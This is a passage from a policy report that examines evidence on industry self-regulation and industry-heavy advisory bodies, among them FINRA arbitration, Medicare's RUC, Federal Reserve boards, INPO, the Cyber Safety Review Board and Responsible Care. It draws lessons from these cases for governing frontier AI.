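This favors whichever side knows the arbitrators better, though it looks fair. Suppose the ten names are numbered from 1, the most favorable to customers, to 10, the most favorable to firms. If both sides know this order, the firm strikes 1 to 4, the customer strikes 7 to 10, and either 5 or 6 gets the case. A customer who knows nothing about the arbitrators can only strike at random. The firm still strikes 1 to 4, so the arbitrator comes from 5 to 10, with an average position of 7.5, before counting any effect of the firm's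 ranking of the remaining names.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied about 5,000 arbitration disputes between 1998 and 2019, using arbitrators' past awards to measure how friendly each was to the industry. On a median claim of $240,000, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded $33,600 less. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be selected than consumer-friendly ones on the same list. This gap in selection grew with a firm's experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer, as one would expect if it arose because firms knew more about the arbitrators than customers did.

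Arbitrators are also paid only for the cases they get. When only firms know arbitrators' records, arbitrators can get more work by favoring firms, so the whole pool may shift in firms' favor. Past awards cannot show how arbitrators would decide without this pressure, so Egan and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate its effect. They concluded that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise awards by an average of $60,000. About 60% of the increase would come from removing firms' advantage in using strikes, and 40% from reversing the shift in the pool. The $60,000 figure is less certain than the 50% difference in selection because it depends on the model's assumptions about what arbitrators consider fair.

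Some reforms that sound friendly to customers could make the problem worse. FINRA has considered raising arbitrators' pay, but in the model, doubling it would lower the average award by $45,000 because arbitrators would have more to gain from pleasing firms. Letting each side strike more arbitrators from the list would also help firms, which know better than customers whom to strike.

There is no evidence that the industry designed the procedure to produce this result. FINRA gives each side the same number of strikes, and it set up a task force in 2014 to examine concerns about bias. The procedure harms customers, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent.

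### Deleting complaints

Arbitrators can also delete complaints from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public website of brokers' records. Many complaints appear there before anyone has verified them, and some are false, so FINRA's rule allows deletion of a customer's complaint if it is false, clearly wrong or factually impossible, or if the broker was not involved.

In *Deleting misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found 6,660 deletion requests from 2007 to 2016, which covered about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits. Arbitrators may hear only the broker's side, because customers who have already settled have little reason to come back and oppose a deletion. The high success rate might also mean that only brokers with strong cases apply, since most of the brokers who gave the researchers an estimate put the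 cost of a request at $25,000 to $50,000.

Brokers who won deletions were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If the deleted complaints had been mostly false, these brokers should have behaved about as well as others. According to earlier research that Honigsberg and Jacob cite, brokers with misconduct still on their public records were more than five times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Deleted complaints therefore seem less informative than those that stay, but an investor would still want to know about them.

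Honigsberg and Jacob then asked whether deletion itself makes brokers behave worse. FINRA gave them the randomly generated lists of arbitrators, some more lenient than others. Brokers with lenient lists were more likely to win, so later differences between them and other brokers probably came from the deletion. Among borderline cases, winning led to about 0.31 more years with a new allegation or another deletion. Repeat deletions seem to have driven this result, so it is stronger evidence that winners had more deletions than that they committed more misconduct. Winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firms.

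### The restricted-firm label

Critics also accuse FINRA of using its powers too little. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, reviewed the restricted-firm label's first year and found that FINRA had not applied it to any firm. SLCG thought at least 13 firms qualified, according to Kahn. Rozen reported in *Despite Rule Change, Finra’s BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* that SLCG had also found only two firms on BrokerCheck subject to an older rule, which requires firms with many brokers from expelled companies to record customer calls.

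FINRA's hearing officer set out the steps of the restricted-firm rule in *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026). Each year FINRA counts six kinds of warning sign at every firm, such as customer settlements of at least $15,000, pending investigations and brokers who came from expelled firms. It divides each count by the firm's number of brokers and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. A firm that reaches two thresholds usually gets a closer look. FINRA's staff can then decide that the firm does not pose a high risk, and a firm that qualifies for the first time may dismiss brokers to get back under the thresholds. Only firms that remain after these steps are labeled restricted, and they may have to put money into a locked account.

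SLCG's 13 firms may have dropped out at one of the later steps, which outsiders cannot see from public records. The finding therefore justifies asking FINRA for an explanation, but it does not prove that FINRA protected the firms. SLCG's clients also include lawyers who may benefit from criticism of FINRA.

In February 2026, FINRA applied the label to Reid & Rudiger, a small New York firm, and demanded a deposit of $133,000. The hearing officer upheld the decision on June 29. By then FINRA had expelled the firm for excessive trading that cost its clients millions of dollars, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) reported. In this case, FINRA applied a rule meant to change a risky firm's behavior too late for it to do much.

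### The case for self-regulation

Thomas, who supports a self-regulatory organization for AI, writes that the SEC has repeatedly weighed self-regulation against the alternatives and each time concluded that the gains in expertise, flexibility and cost outweighed the risk of capture. The SEC made a similar case in its 1996 report, while also documenting the NASD's failures. It argued that industry members understand the business and can respond quickly to problems, and that a self-regulator can demand higher ethical standards than the law requires.

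The SEC has a stake in this question, because if FINRA closed, the SEC would need to almost double its budget to replace it, and Congress might refuse. But the cost is also an argument for self-regulation, because a public regulator with too few inspectors would miss a lot of misconduct. SEC staff reported in 2011 that in the previous year the agency had examined only about 9% of investment advisers, whom it regulates directly. Around that time, FINRA and the SEC together examined more than half of brokerage firms each year.

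Even this comparison does not show which system works better. Advisers and brokers do different jobs, and nearly half of the brokers in Honigsberg and Jacob's data were also registered as advisers. A regulator that inspects firms more often may also be more lenient in each inspection. Nobody has run a fair test, which would put similar firms under each kind of regulator and compare the harm to their customers.

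FINRA does punish large firms. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty. In April 2026 Ameriprise agreed to pay a fine of $450,000 and return $993,950 to customers over poor supervision of annuity sales, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026). These cases don't show how often FINRA lets large members off. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

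### Why control moved to the SEC

The Cato essay calls the SEC's growing role the "federalization" of self-regulation. One cause was that every time an exchange or association neglected its duties, Congress or the SEC responded with more supervision. The 1996 case followed the same pattern, but by then the 1975 amendments let the SEC demand specific reforms from the NASD. In 1960, the SEC might have had to choose between writing a new rule and threatening to shut the organization down.

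Compulsory membership was another cause. When a firm cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, expulsion is much like losing a government license, and courts have become less willing to let a private body impose it without prompt SEC review. Supervision protects investors and member firms, but it slows the organization down, as the history of the restricted-firm rule shows, and speed is one of the main reasons to choose self-regulation.

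### How outsiders exposed and changed these practices

Public data made the odd-eighths case possible, because two academics could study Nasdaq's quotes without the NASD's permission. Dealers began to change their behavior soon after the press reported the findings in May 1994, before the SEC had opened its formal inquiry. The studies of arbitration also used public data, from FINRA's database of awards. If an AI body tested models in private, outsiders would have much less data to study.

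It also helped when the people losing money were organized. Pension funds and other large investors had good reason to fight fixed commissions and enough money to do it. On Nasdaq, investors filed class actions that the dealers settled for about $1 billion, and the small trading firms filed thousands of complaints that dealers had not honored their quotes. The New York Stock Exchange, which competed with Nasdaq, told at least one company in 1989 that Nasdaq's spreads were too wide.

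But neither data nor complaints could force the NASD to act. Until 1994 it ignored a memo from one of its own executives, an article in *Forbes* and a survey in which investors expressed concern about collusion. The SEC, by contrast, could demand telephone recordings, question traders under oath and punish the NASD if it refused to change.

Individual customers are harder to organize because few of them go to arbitration more than once. An association of investors' lawyers partly made up for this by collecting arbitration awards that deleted complaints and sharing them with Honigsberg and Jacob. After years of criticism, the SEC approved stricter rules that took effect in October 2023. A broker who makes a separate request to delete a customer's complaint must now persuade all three members of a randomly chosen panel, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. In ordinary customer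 disputes, both sides still help choose the arbitrators by striking names from a list.

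## Do companies with seats on advisory committees get more favorable decisions?

Committees seem to favor interests that resemble their members'. The best evidence comes from a committee of doctors that advises on US medical prices. The more a proposal's sponsors had in common with the committee's members, the higher the price they got. The evidence from other fields is less certain, because a company that wins a seat is usually large and well connected and might have gotten favorable decisions without one.

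### Pricing doctors' work

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, approves about $90 billion a year in fees from its price list for doctors, according to *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels* (Skopec and Berenson, 2025). Each service has units for the doctor's work, practice costs and liability insurance. Medicare adjusts these units for local costs, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount, which was $35.83 in 2014. Because Medicare works within a fixed budget, a higher price for one service is mostly offset by lower prices for others.

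Medicare cannot easily judge how much work each of several thousand medical services takes, so it asks for recommendations from the Relative Value Scale Update Committee, which the American Medical Association convenes. Most members represent medical specialties. A specialty's professional society surveys its own doctors about the time and effort a service takes, then proposes a value for the work. The committee needs a two-thirds vote to approve a proposal. Medicare makes the final decision, but it has historically accepted about 90% of the committee's recommendations, so in practice the committee sets most of the values.

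*Industry Input in Policy Making* (Chan and Dickstein, 2019) uses the committee's own records of proposals from 1992 to 2013 to test whether proposals got higher prices when their sponsors' interests were close to those of the members. Prices show the size of a favor, which a yes-or-no vote on a drug does not.

The committee bars members from discussing their own society's proposals, but that does not remove every conflict of interest. Suppose orthopedic surgeons propose a high price for a spinal operation. Hand surgeons may never perform it, but they share many other procedures with orthopedic surgeons and so benefit from many of the same price changes.

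To measure this closeness, which they call affiliation, Chan and Dickstein calculated how each specialty divided its work among 11,252 services. If σ(i,s) is the share of specialty s's work that consists of service i, the affiliation between specialties s and t is

a(s,t) = −√( Σᵢ (σ(i,s) − σ(i,t))² ).

Suppose one specialty does 50% office visits and 50% joint surgery, and a second does 50% office visits, 30% joint surgery and 20% hand surgery. Their shares differ by 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so their affiliation is −0.28. A third specialty that only examines tissue samples would have an affiliation of −1.22 with the first. Two specialties with identical shares would have the highest possible score, zero, and any change in prices would change their incomes by the same proportion.

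Many proposals have several sponsors. For each specialty on the committee, Chan and Dickstein used the score of the sponsor closest to it, then averaged these scores across the committee.

### Did affiliation cause the higher prices?

Surgeons hold many of the seats, and surgery may warrant high prices because it is difficult, so a simple comparison of prices would be misleading. Chan and Dickstein instead compared proposals at the same meeting and adjusted for which specialties perform each service, its previous price, the kind of patients who receive it, the time doctors said it took and the words in its official description.

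Most of the remaining differences in affiliation came from which societies happened to sponsor a proposal. A typical proposal could have had as many as a dozen sponsors, but 98% of proposals had five or fewer. Surveys cost money, and a society that was busy with another proposal at the same meeting was less likely to join. Two similar services could therefore have different sponsors for reasons unrelated to their value.

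Raising affiliation by one standard deviation raised the price by about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 17%. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 90th raised it by 17%.

The sponsors did not join at random, so hidden differences between services could still explain part of this. Societies might, for example, join proposals they expect to succeed. But Chan and Dickstein found no sign that services with more affiliated sponsors were more valuable, or that societies waited for meetings with friendlier members. They calculated that hidden differences would have to matter 3.9 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole effect.

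Members might also know more about specialties like their own. But better knowledge should reveal some prices that are too high as well as some that are too low, so it alone would not lead an unbiased committee to give its allies higher prices on average.

Having allies on the committee mattered more than having a seat. Emergency medicine had a seat at all 63 meetings in the data, yet its income would rise by 17% if every proposal had the same affiliation with the committee. Emergency doctors bill under codes that few others use, so other members gain little from raising those prices. Infectious disease specialists had a seat at only nine meetings, but they would lose 5.8% of their income in that case.

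Internal medicine, which had an average of 1.5 seats, would gain less than 1% if it had four. Equalizing affiliation would move about $1.3 billion a year in Medicare spending between specialties. Assigning seats by the number of doctors in each specialty, as some critics want, would generally move only about a fifth as much.

### What the committee learns from its allies

Affiliation also changed the evidence that sponsors submitted. Chan and Dickstein estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in affiliation cut the number of doctors each society surveyed by 33% and the number who responded by 41%. Part of this may be because larger groups of sponsors divide the work. Adjusting for the number of sponsors reduces the drop in doctors surveyed to about 15% and makes the drop in responses too small to distinguish from chance. Still, societies seem to have put less effort into their evidence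 when they had closer ties to the committee.

A survey can measure how long an operation takes, but its stress and complexity are harder to verify. The theory of biased advice predicts that people will be franker about such things with listeners who share their interests. To test this, Chan and Dickstein looked at private insurers, which often base their prices on Medicare's. An insurer has reason to follow a Medicare price more closely if it thinks the price reflects real knowledge of the service.

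When Medicare raised the price of a service by 10% on the committee's advice, insurers raised theirs by about 6.4% if the proposal's sponsors had above-average affiliation with the committee, and by 5.2% otherwise. When large Medicare price changes did not come from the committee, insurers changed their prices by only 3.3% for every 10% change. Proposals from more affiliated sponsors may therefore have led to prices that were too high on average but better reflected the difference between hard and easy services.

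This evidence is weaker than the evidence of bias, because insurers may follow some prices more closely for other reasons, such as the doctors' bargaining skill. Chan and Dickstein tested several other explanations and still found the pattern. They also suggest that insurers recognize the bias and pay somewhat less to offset it, but that discount almost disappears when Chan and Dickstein compare price changes for the same service.

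The study compares proposals with one another, so it cannot show what would happen without the committee, and it would miss any exaggeration that was equal across specialties. Skopec and Berenson, two researchers at the Urban Institute, argue that such exaggeration is common. The committee estimates that freezing off a wart takes 23 minutes, while the treatment takes seconds. It allows six minutes for reading an electrocardiogram, but one study that timed doctors found they usually took less than 15 seconds.

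An anonymous committee member told an earlier researcher that members rarely object to another specialty's inflated values because objecting would "invite retaliation". When Medicare proposes a lower value, specialty societies organize their members to send in objections. Nobody organizes a campaign for the lower value, and Medicare usually gives way. Wagner described a similarly lopsided record in pollution rules.

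Medicare has recently become more skeptical of the committee. In 2025 it cited the committee's "inherent conflicts of interest" when it proposed an across-the-board cut, and it reduced the values of most services by 2.5% for 2026, as TechTarget reported. But it still accepted 90% of the committee's recommendations that year, according to UHMS's *American Medical Association's Topline Summary* (2025). In July 2026 Medicare proposed several billing codes of its own, a possible first step away from the committee, as the Endocrine Society's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* noted.

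### Bankers on Federal Reserve boards

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has 12 regional Reserve Banks that supervise many commercial banks. Each has nine directors, and commercial banks elect three of them, usually bankers, to represent the banks. The directors oversee the Reserve Bank as an organization and do not decide individual supervisory cases. At a 2019 conference, three Reserve Bank presidents defended having bankers on the boards, saying that bankers know their local markets and understand the Reserve Banks' operations, which are largely banking operations (ABA Banking Journal, 2019).

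Investors seem to think the seats are worth having. *Good News for Some Banks* (Adams, 2017) found that a bank's share price rose by about 1% when one of its executives won a seat. An earlier paper by Adams, covering 1990 to 2009, found that the average share-price reaction was positive only for banks, although executives from other kinds of companies also joined the boards. Prestige alone probably does not explain the increase, since the other companies would have gained it too.

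A higher share price doesn't show why a seat is valuable. Investors might expect easier supervision or early information. They might also take the election as a sign that the bank is healthy, which would raise the price even if the seat brought no benefit.

Adams found some evidence that directors gain information. When bankers bought shares in their own banks, the market reacted 1.3% more strongly if they were serving on a Reserve Bank board. She compared the same people on and off the boards, which rules out that directors were just better investors to begin with. But the reaction shows what other investors believed the directors knew, and they could have been mistaken.

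Adams also found that the Federal Reserve's enforcement actions appeared milder for banks with a director on a board. An alternative explanation is that well-run banks might be more likely to win seats and also deserve milder treatment. Adams tried to account for this with an instrumental variable, which affects who serves on a board but should not otherwise affect enforcement. Her estimate is reliable only if that assumption holds, and she words the finding cautiously.

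A European study gives some reason to think that closeness to a supervisor is itself valuable to companies. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) examined the people who run national banking supervisors, about a third of whom had worked in finance. Bank shares rose when a former banker joined a supervisor's board and fell when someone without a finance background did. The researchers thought the former bankers' closeness to the industry explained this better than their expertise did. But these people had left their banks, so the study is more about the revolving door than about seats for companies.

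Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura of the University of Michigan reported in 2009 that banks with an executive on a Reserve Bank board were 31% more likely to receive money from the government's main bank rescue program during the 2007–09 financial crisis. They accounted for differences in the banks' size and finances, but could not rule out that banks with seats were also better connected in other ways.

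Congress asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the Federal Reserve Banks' boards, and GAO published *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* in 2011. Many institutions with links to directors had borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programs. JPMorgan Chase took part in several while its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, sat on the New York board. But GAO found no evidence that the boards had directly decided who could borrow or on what terms, according to American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said GAO had found no special treatment of directors' firms.

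A conflict of interest can arise quickly. Stephen Friedman was chairman of the New York Fed's board and a director of Goldman Sachs when Goldman came under the Federal Reserve's supervision in September 2008, which made him ineligible for his seat. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and he bought more Goldman shares while the request was pending. He resigned in May 2009.

GAO's review is good evidence that directors did not formally vote on loans to their own banks. It is weaker evidence about informal influence, which leaves few records. Large banks also needed emergency loans whether or not they had a director, so their borrowing does not show that a seat helped them.

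The issue came up again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had been a director of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Adams wrote in ProMarket that such directorships let banks influence the governance of their own supervisor. But many banks without a seat on a Reserve Bank's board have also been weakly supervised, and nobody has shown that Becker's seat weakened the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

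### The fuel tank rule

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, concluded that fuel vapor in the center wing tank had ignited. The board wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop large airplanes from flying with explosive mixtures in their tanks. An explosion needs both a spark and enough oxygen, and the board suggested reducing the oxygen by filling the empty space in the tanks with nitrogen, a method called inerting.

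The FAA took the problem to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which airlines, manufacturers and others advise on safety rules. In 1998, a first working group recommended a rule to limit flammable vapor in new airplane designs, and thought that pumping nitrogen into the fuel tanks on the ground might be affordable.

The FAA then asked a second group to study inerting in detail and draft a possible rule. Ten organizations submitted the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001). Five were trade associations for airlines, manufacturers and oil companies, and two were unions. The other three were the FAA, the European regulator and one passenger group, the National Air Disaster Alliance/Foundation.

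The group advised against any rule on inerting. It concluded that the costs would "far exceed the benefits", as FlightGlobal reported, but strongly recommended more research. FAA's history of the work, *Fuel Tank Protection*, describes the group as highly contentious. The passenger group filed a formal dissent in March 2002.

The FAA did its own research. Its engineers designed a simpler system that passes compressed air from the engines through bundles of hollow fibers, which separate out the nitrogen. Their tests showed that a tank was safe at low altitude with up to about 12% oxygen, while military systems had aimed for about 9%, so the new system could be smaller. It also didn't need the heavy compressors that had made earlier designs expensive. The FAA flight-tested it with Airbus and on a NASA 747.

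The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005. The following year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the safety board's chairman complained that airliners still had no inerting systems ten years after the accident, and that the proposal left out cargo airplanes and most wing tanks. The final rule, FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), required airlines either to limit how often the most dangerous tanks contained flammable vapor or to install something that would stop an ignition from destroying the airplane. It did not prescribe a technology, because several affordable ones existed by then.

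The working group's advice suited the companies that would have had to pay for inerting, but that does not prove bad faith. Its estimates may have been reasonable for the systems it examined, and it asked for the research that later changed the conclusion. The FAA might also have rejected inerting in 2001 without the group's advice, since it had to weigh the costs of any rule against the benefits. We can't tell from a single case, with no comparison, how much of the delay the committee caused.

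The case does show the danger of treating a committee's cost estimate as fixed. Companies that don't want a rule gain little by looking for a cheaper way to comply with it. The FAA could look for one itself because it had its own laboratory and engineers.

### European Commission expert groups

The European Commission consults hundreds of expert groups, including the AI ethics group on which Metzinger served, as it prepares laws and policies. The political scientists Åse Gornitzka and Ulf Sverdrup built a database of more than 1,200 of these groups and reported in 2008 that officials from member states were the most common participants. Business can therefore look less important in a count of all members than it is among the outside interests.

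In 2013 the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation, a coalition that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members of advisory groups that the European Commission had created over the previous year and found that big business had more seats than all other outside interests combined. The European Parliament twice froze part of the groups' budget over such imbalances, and the Commission tightened its rules on selection and disclosure in 2016.

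There is much less research on whether these seats bring influence. In a 2015 article, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall compared what lobbyists wanted with what they got on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. They found that business did worse than citizen groups, largely because companies were often defending existing rules that the Commission and Parliament wanted to change.

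This is a useful warning against assuming that the side with the most seats wins. But the three researchers compared business with citizen groups, rather than comparing organizations that had seats with similar ones that didn't. They also started with laws the Commission had already decided to propose. Expert groups often work before that point, so a company that persuaded the Commission to drop an idea would not appear in the data as a winner.

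The Commission now recruits many outside members through public calls for applications. If it published its rankings of the applicants, researchers could run a better test by comparing organizations that narrowly won a seat with those that narrowly missed one, to see whose positions ended up in the Commission's proposals.

### Allies, costs and independent measurements

Most members of Medicare's committee would benefit from high medical prices, and most members of the fuel tank group would bear the cost of inerting. Patients and passengers had little or no representation. Both bodies could therefore produce advice that suited the industry without any member being corrupt. A rule that only stops members from voting on their own company's case would not have changed much in either body.

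The same could happen on an AI committee. A chip maker, a cloud company and an investor may all depend on the same developer's sales, even if none of them builds frontier models. If the developer withdrew from a discussion of its own safety tests, these three could still argue for a lenient result. An agency could look for such links by asking each member how much of its income depends on each developer, much as Chan and Dickstein compared specialties by the services they perform.

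The FAA and Medicare differed most in how they used their ability to check the advice. The FAA built and flew a system that the industry's representatives had called too expensive. Since 2014, Medicare has had authority to spend $2 million a year on collecting better data about doctors' work, a small sum next to the $90 billion in fees that depend on how that work is valued. According to Skopec and Berenson, Medicare still has no method of its own for valuing it.

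## When have such bodies been strict with industry?

Two US bodies with a large role for industry have been strict with companies. One inspects nuclear power plants, and the other blamed Microsoft for a Chinese break-in to government email. The chemical industry set up a program with aims similar to those of the nuclear body, but its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. The nuclear inspectors had real penalties and a strong regulator behind them, while the chemical program relied mostly on persuasion.

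### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident injured nobody, but the cleanup cost more than $1 billion and some people called for an end to nuclear power. That December the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets safety standards for the plants and inspects them. The companies fund and oversee INPO, but according to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they also gave it "ample authority" to press them for changes.

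INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff on loan from other plants. INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and discusses the results with the company's chief executive. The chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual conference, but INPO keeps the grades confidential from the public. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed the grades, the confidentiality and the pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works.

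A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that by 2000 INPO had twice given its findings to the NRC, which made its own inspections and ordered one shutdown. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO sharply criticized the owner's management early in 1988, and the company's president and chairman both left.

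In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known history of INPO, Rees considered the organization a success. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* (Omarova 2011) draws on his work to explain how an industry can come to regulate itself. In a "community of fate", companies accept limits on their own behavior because they expect one company's failure to hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, plant owners feared that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants. Through frequent inspections and shared information, they then learned to treat safety as a management duty as well as an engineering problem.

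Rees also recognized that INPO had unusual advantages. As King and Lenox note, it dealt with few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). But this is a better measure of reliability than of safety, because an owner can keep a reactor running by putting off inspections as well as by maintaining it properly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose owner had delayed an inspection, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time.

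It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All US nuclear operators belong to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident, and from the late 1990s many states deregulated electricity, which gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gave the plants' staff "the bulk of the credit". INPO probably helped, since it inspected every plant and spread good practices among them.

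### The board that blamed Microsoft

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to investigate major cyberattacks and recommend improvements. About half its members were senior federal officials, and most of the others worked for companies, including Google and Verizon.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers forged logins with a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in 2021. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems let it open business and government email too. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, using activity logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra.

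The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The board interviewed other large cloud companies and found that they used protections Microsoft lacked. It also criticized Microsoft for leaving up an inaccurate September 2023 post about how the key used in the breach was probably stolen. The company admitted the error to the board in November but did not correct the post until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

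Microsoft agreed to carry out every recommendation. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security goals. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the board with these changes. Greene helped design the board and later served on it, so he is not a neutral judge. Microsoft had also already announced a security drive in November 2023. But the report clearly increased the pressure on the company.

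The board could be this blunt partly because of who took part. Members had to disclose all their assets and income, and government ethics lawyers checked them for conflicts before each review. In *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), the board's chair explained that the deputy chair, Google's head of security engineering, withdrew because Google competes with Microsoft, and that a handful of others also stepped aside. Eight of the 12 remaining members were federal officials, and none of the other four worked for a major cloud company.

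These members may have been biased. The government was a victim of the breach, so its officials had reason to be angry with Microsoft. The replacement deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. A harsh report about one company can benefit its rivals, which is one reason to check whether the evidence supports the findings. In this case, Microsoft accepted the recommendations and had admitted the error in its own post.

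The board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Microsoft answered its questions, but some companies that hackers had attacked refused to provide information for an earlier review. Silvers, the chair, asked Congress for a limited subpoena power that only the federal members could vote to use. Greene also supported a subpoena power, and he wanted the board to be able to add temporary voting members because frequent recusals could leave it without the right expertise.

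Greene thinks the biggest mistake was probably tying the board so closely to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA also helps companies recover from attacks, and some feared it would share what those companies told it with the board. CISA's director and the secretary of homeland security could choose the board's cases. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies broke into several federal agencies, but its first review covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

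In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of both the AI Safety and Security Board and the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Cyber Safety Review Board had just begun to investigate a Chinese hack of US telecommunications companies. A former member said any replacements would probably have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The administration kept the order that had created the board but had appointed no new members by September 2025. There is no evidence that companies asked for the dismissals, but because Congress had never put the board into law, the administration could dismiss its members with a memo.

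### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a program of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

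These rules covered methods rather than results. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much and how, so using less office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the rules didn't require an outside check. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

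King and Lenox used federal data on toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. To weight the emissions, they divided the pounds of each chemical emitted by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is 1 pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for mild ones, so a pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

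Members started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved no faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members began improving faster after the program started. King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen" by making clean and dirty companies harder to tell apart.

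The program may have pushed companies outside it to clean up by drawing attention to them, which this comparison would miss. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But none of their tests showed that membership had made companies improve faster.

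Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and reported in 2013 that the program had raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16%. But in a separate paper, they found that it had cut accidents by more than half. The industry's shared reputation could explain both results. An explosion makes the news and damages the reputation of every chemical company, while few people notice slightly higher emissions at one plant. Companies had more reason to prevent one another's accidents than one another's routine pollution.

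The association later tightened the program. Its representative told The Duke Chronicle in 2002 that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*).

### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Nuclear and chemical companies both faced a public backlash after a disaster, so a shared fate alone cannot explain why the nuclear industry's body, INPO, was stricter than the chemical industry's. The table compares the two industries with frontier AI on four conditions that probably mattered.

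| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes, and owners share the cost | Yes for disasters, less so for routine pollution | Probably, but rivals might also gain |
| Companies can observe one another | Staff from other plants join inspections | Companies assessed themselves | Developers control what outsiders see |
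| Sanctions are real | Grades, insurance costs and reports to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | No common penalties |
| A regulator can step in | The NRC can close a plant | No regulator enforced the program's codes | Case by case in the US, with wider powers in the EU |

The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked most of these advantages. It could be strict because federal officials held most of the votes, members with conflicts of interest withdrew, and the public could read its findings. This arrangement worked for investigating a single breach, but the board could not inspect every company year after year.

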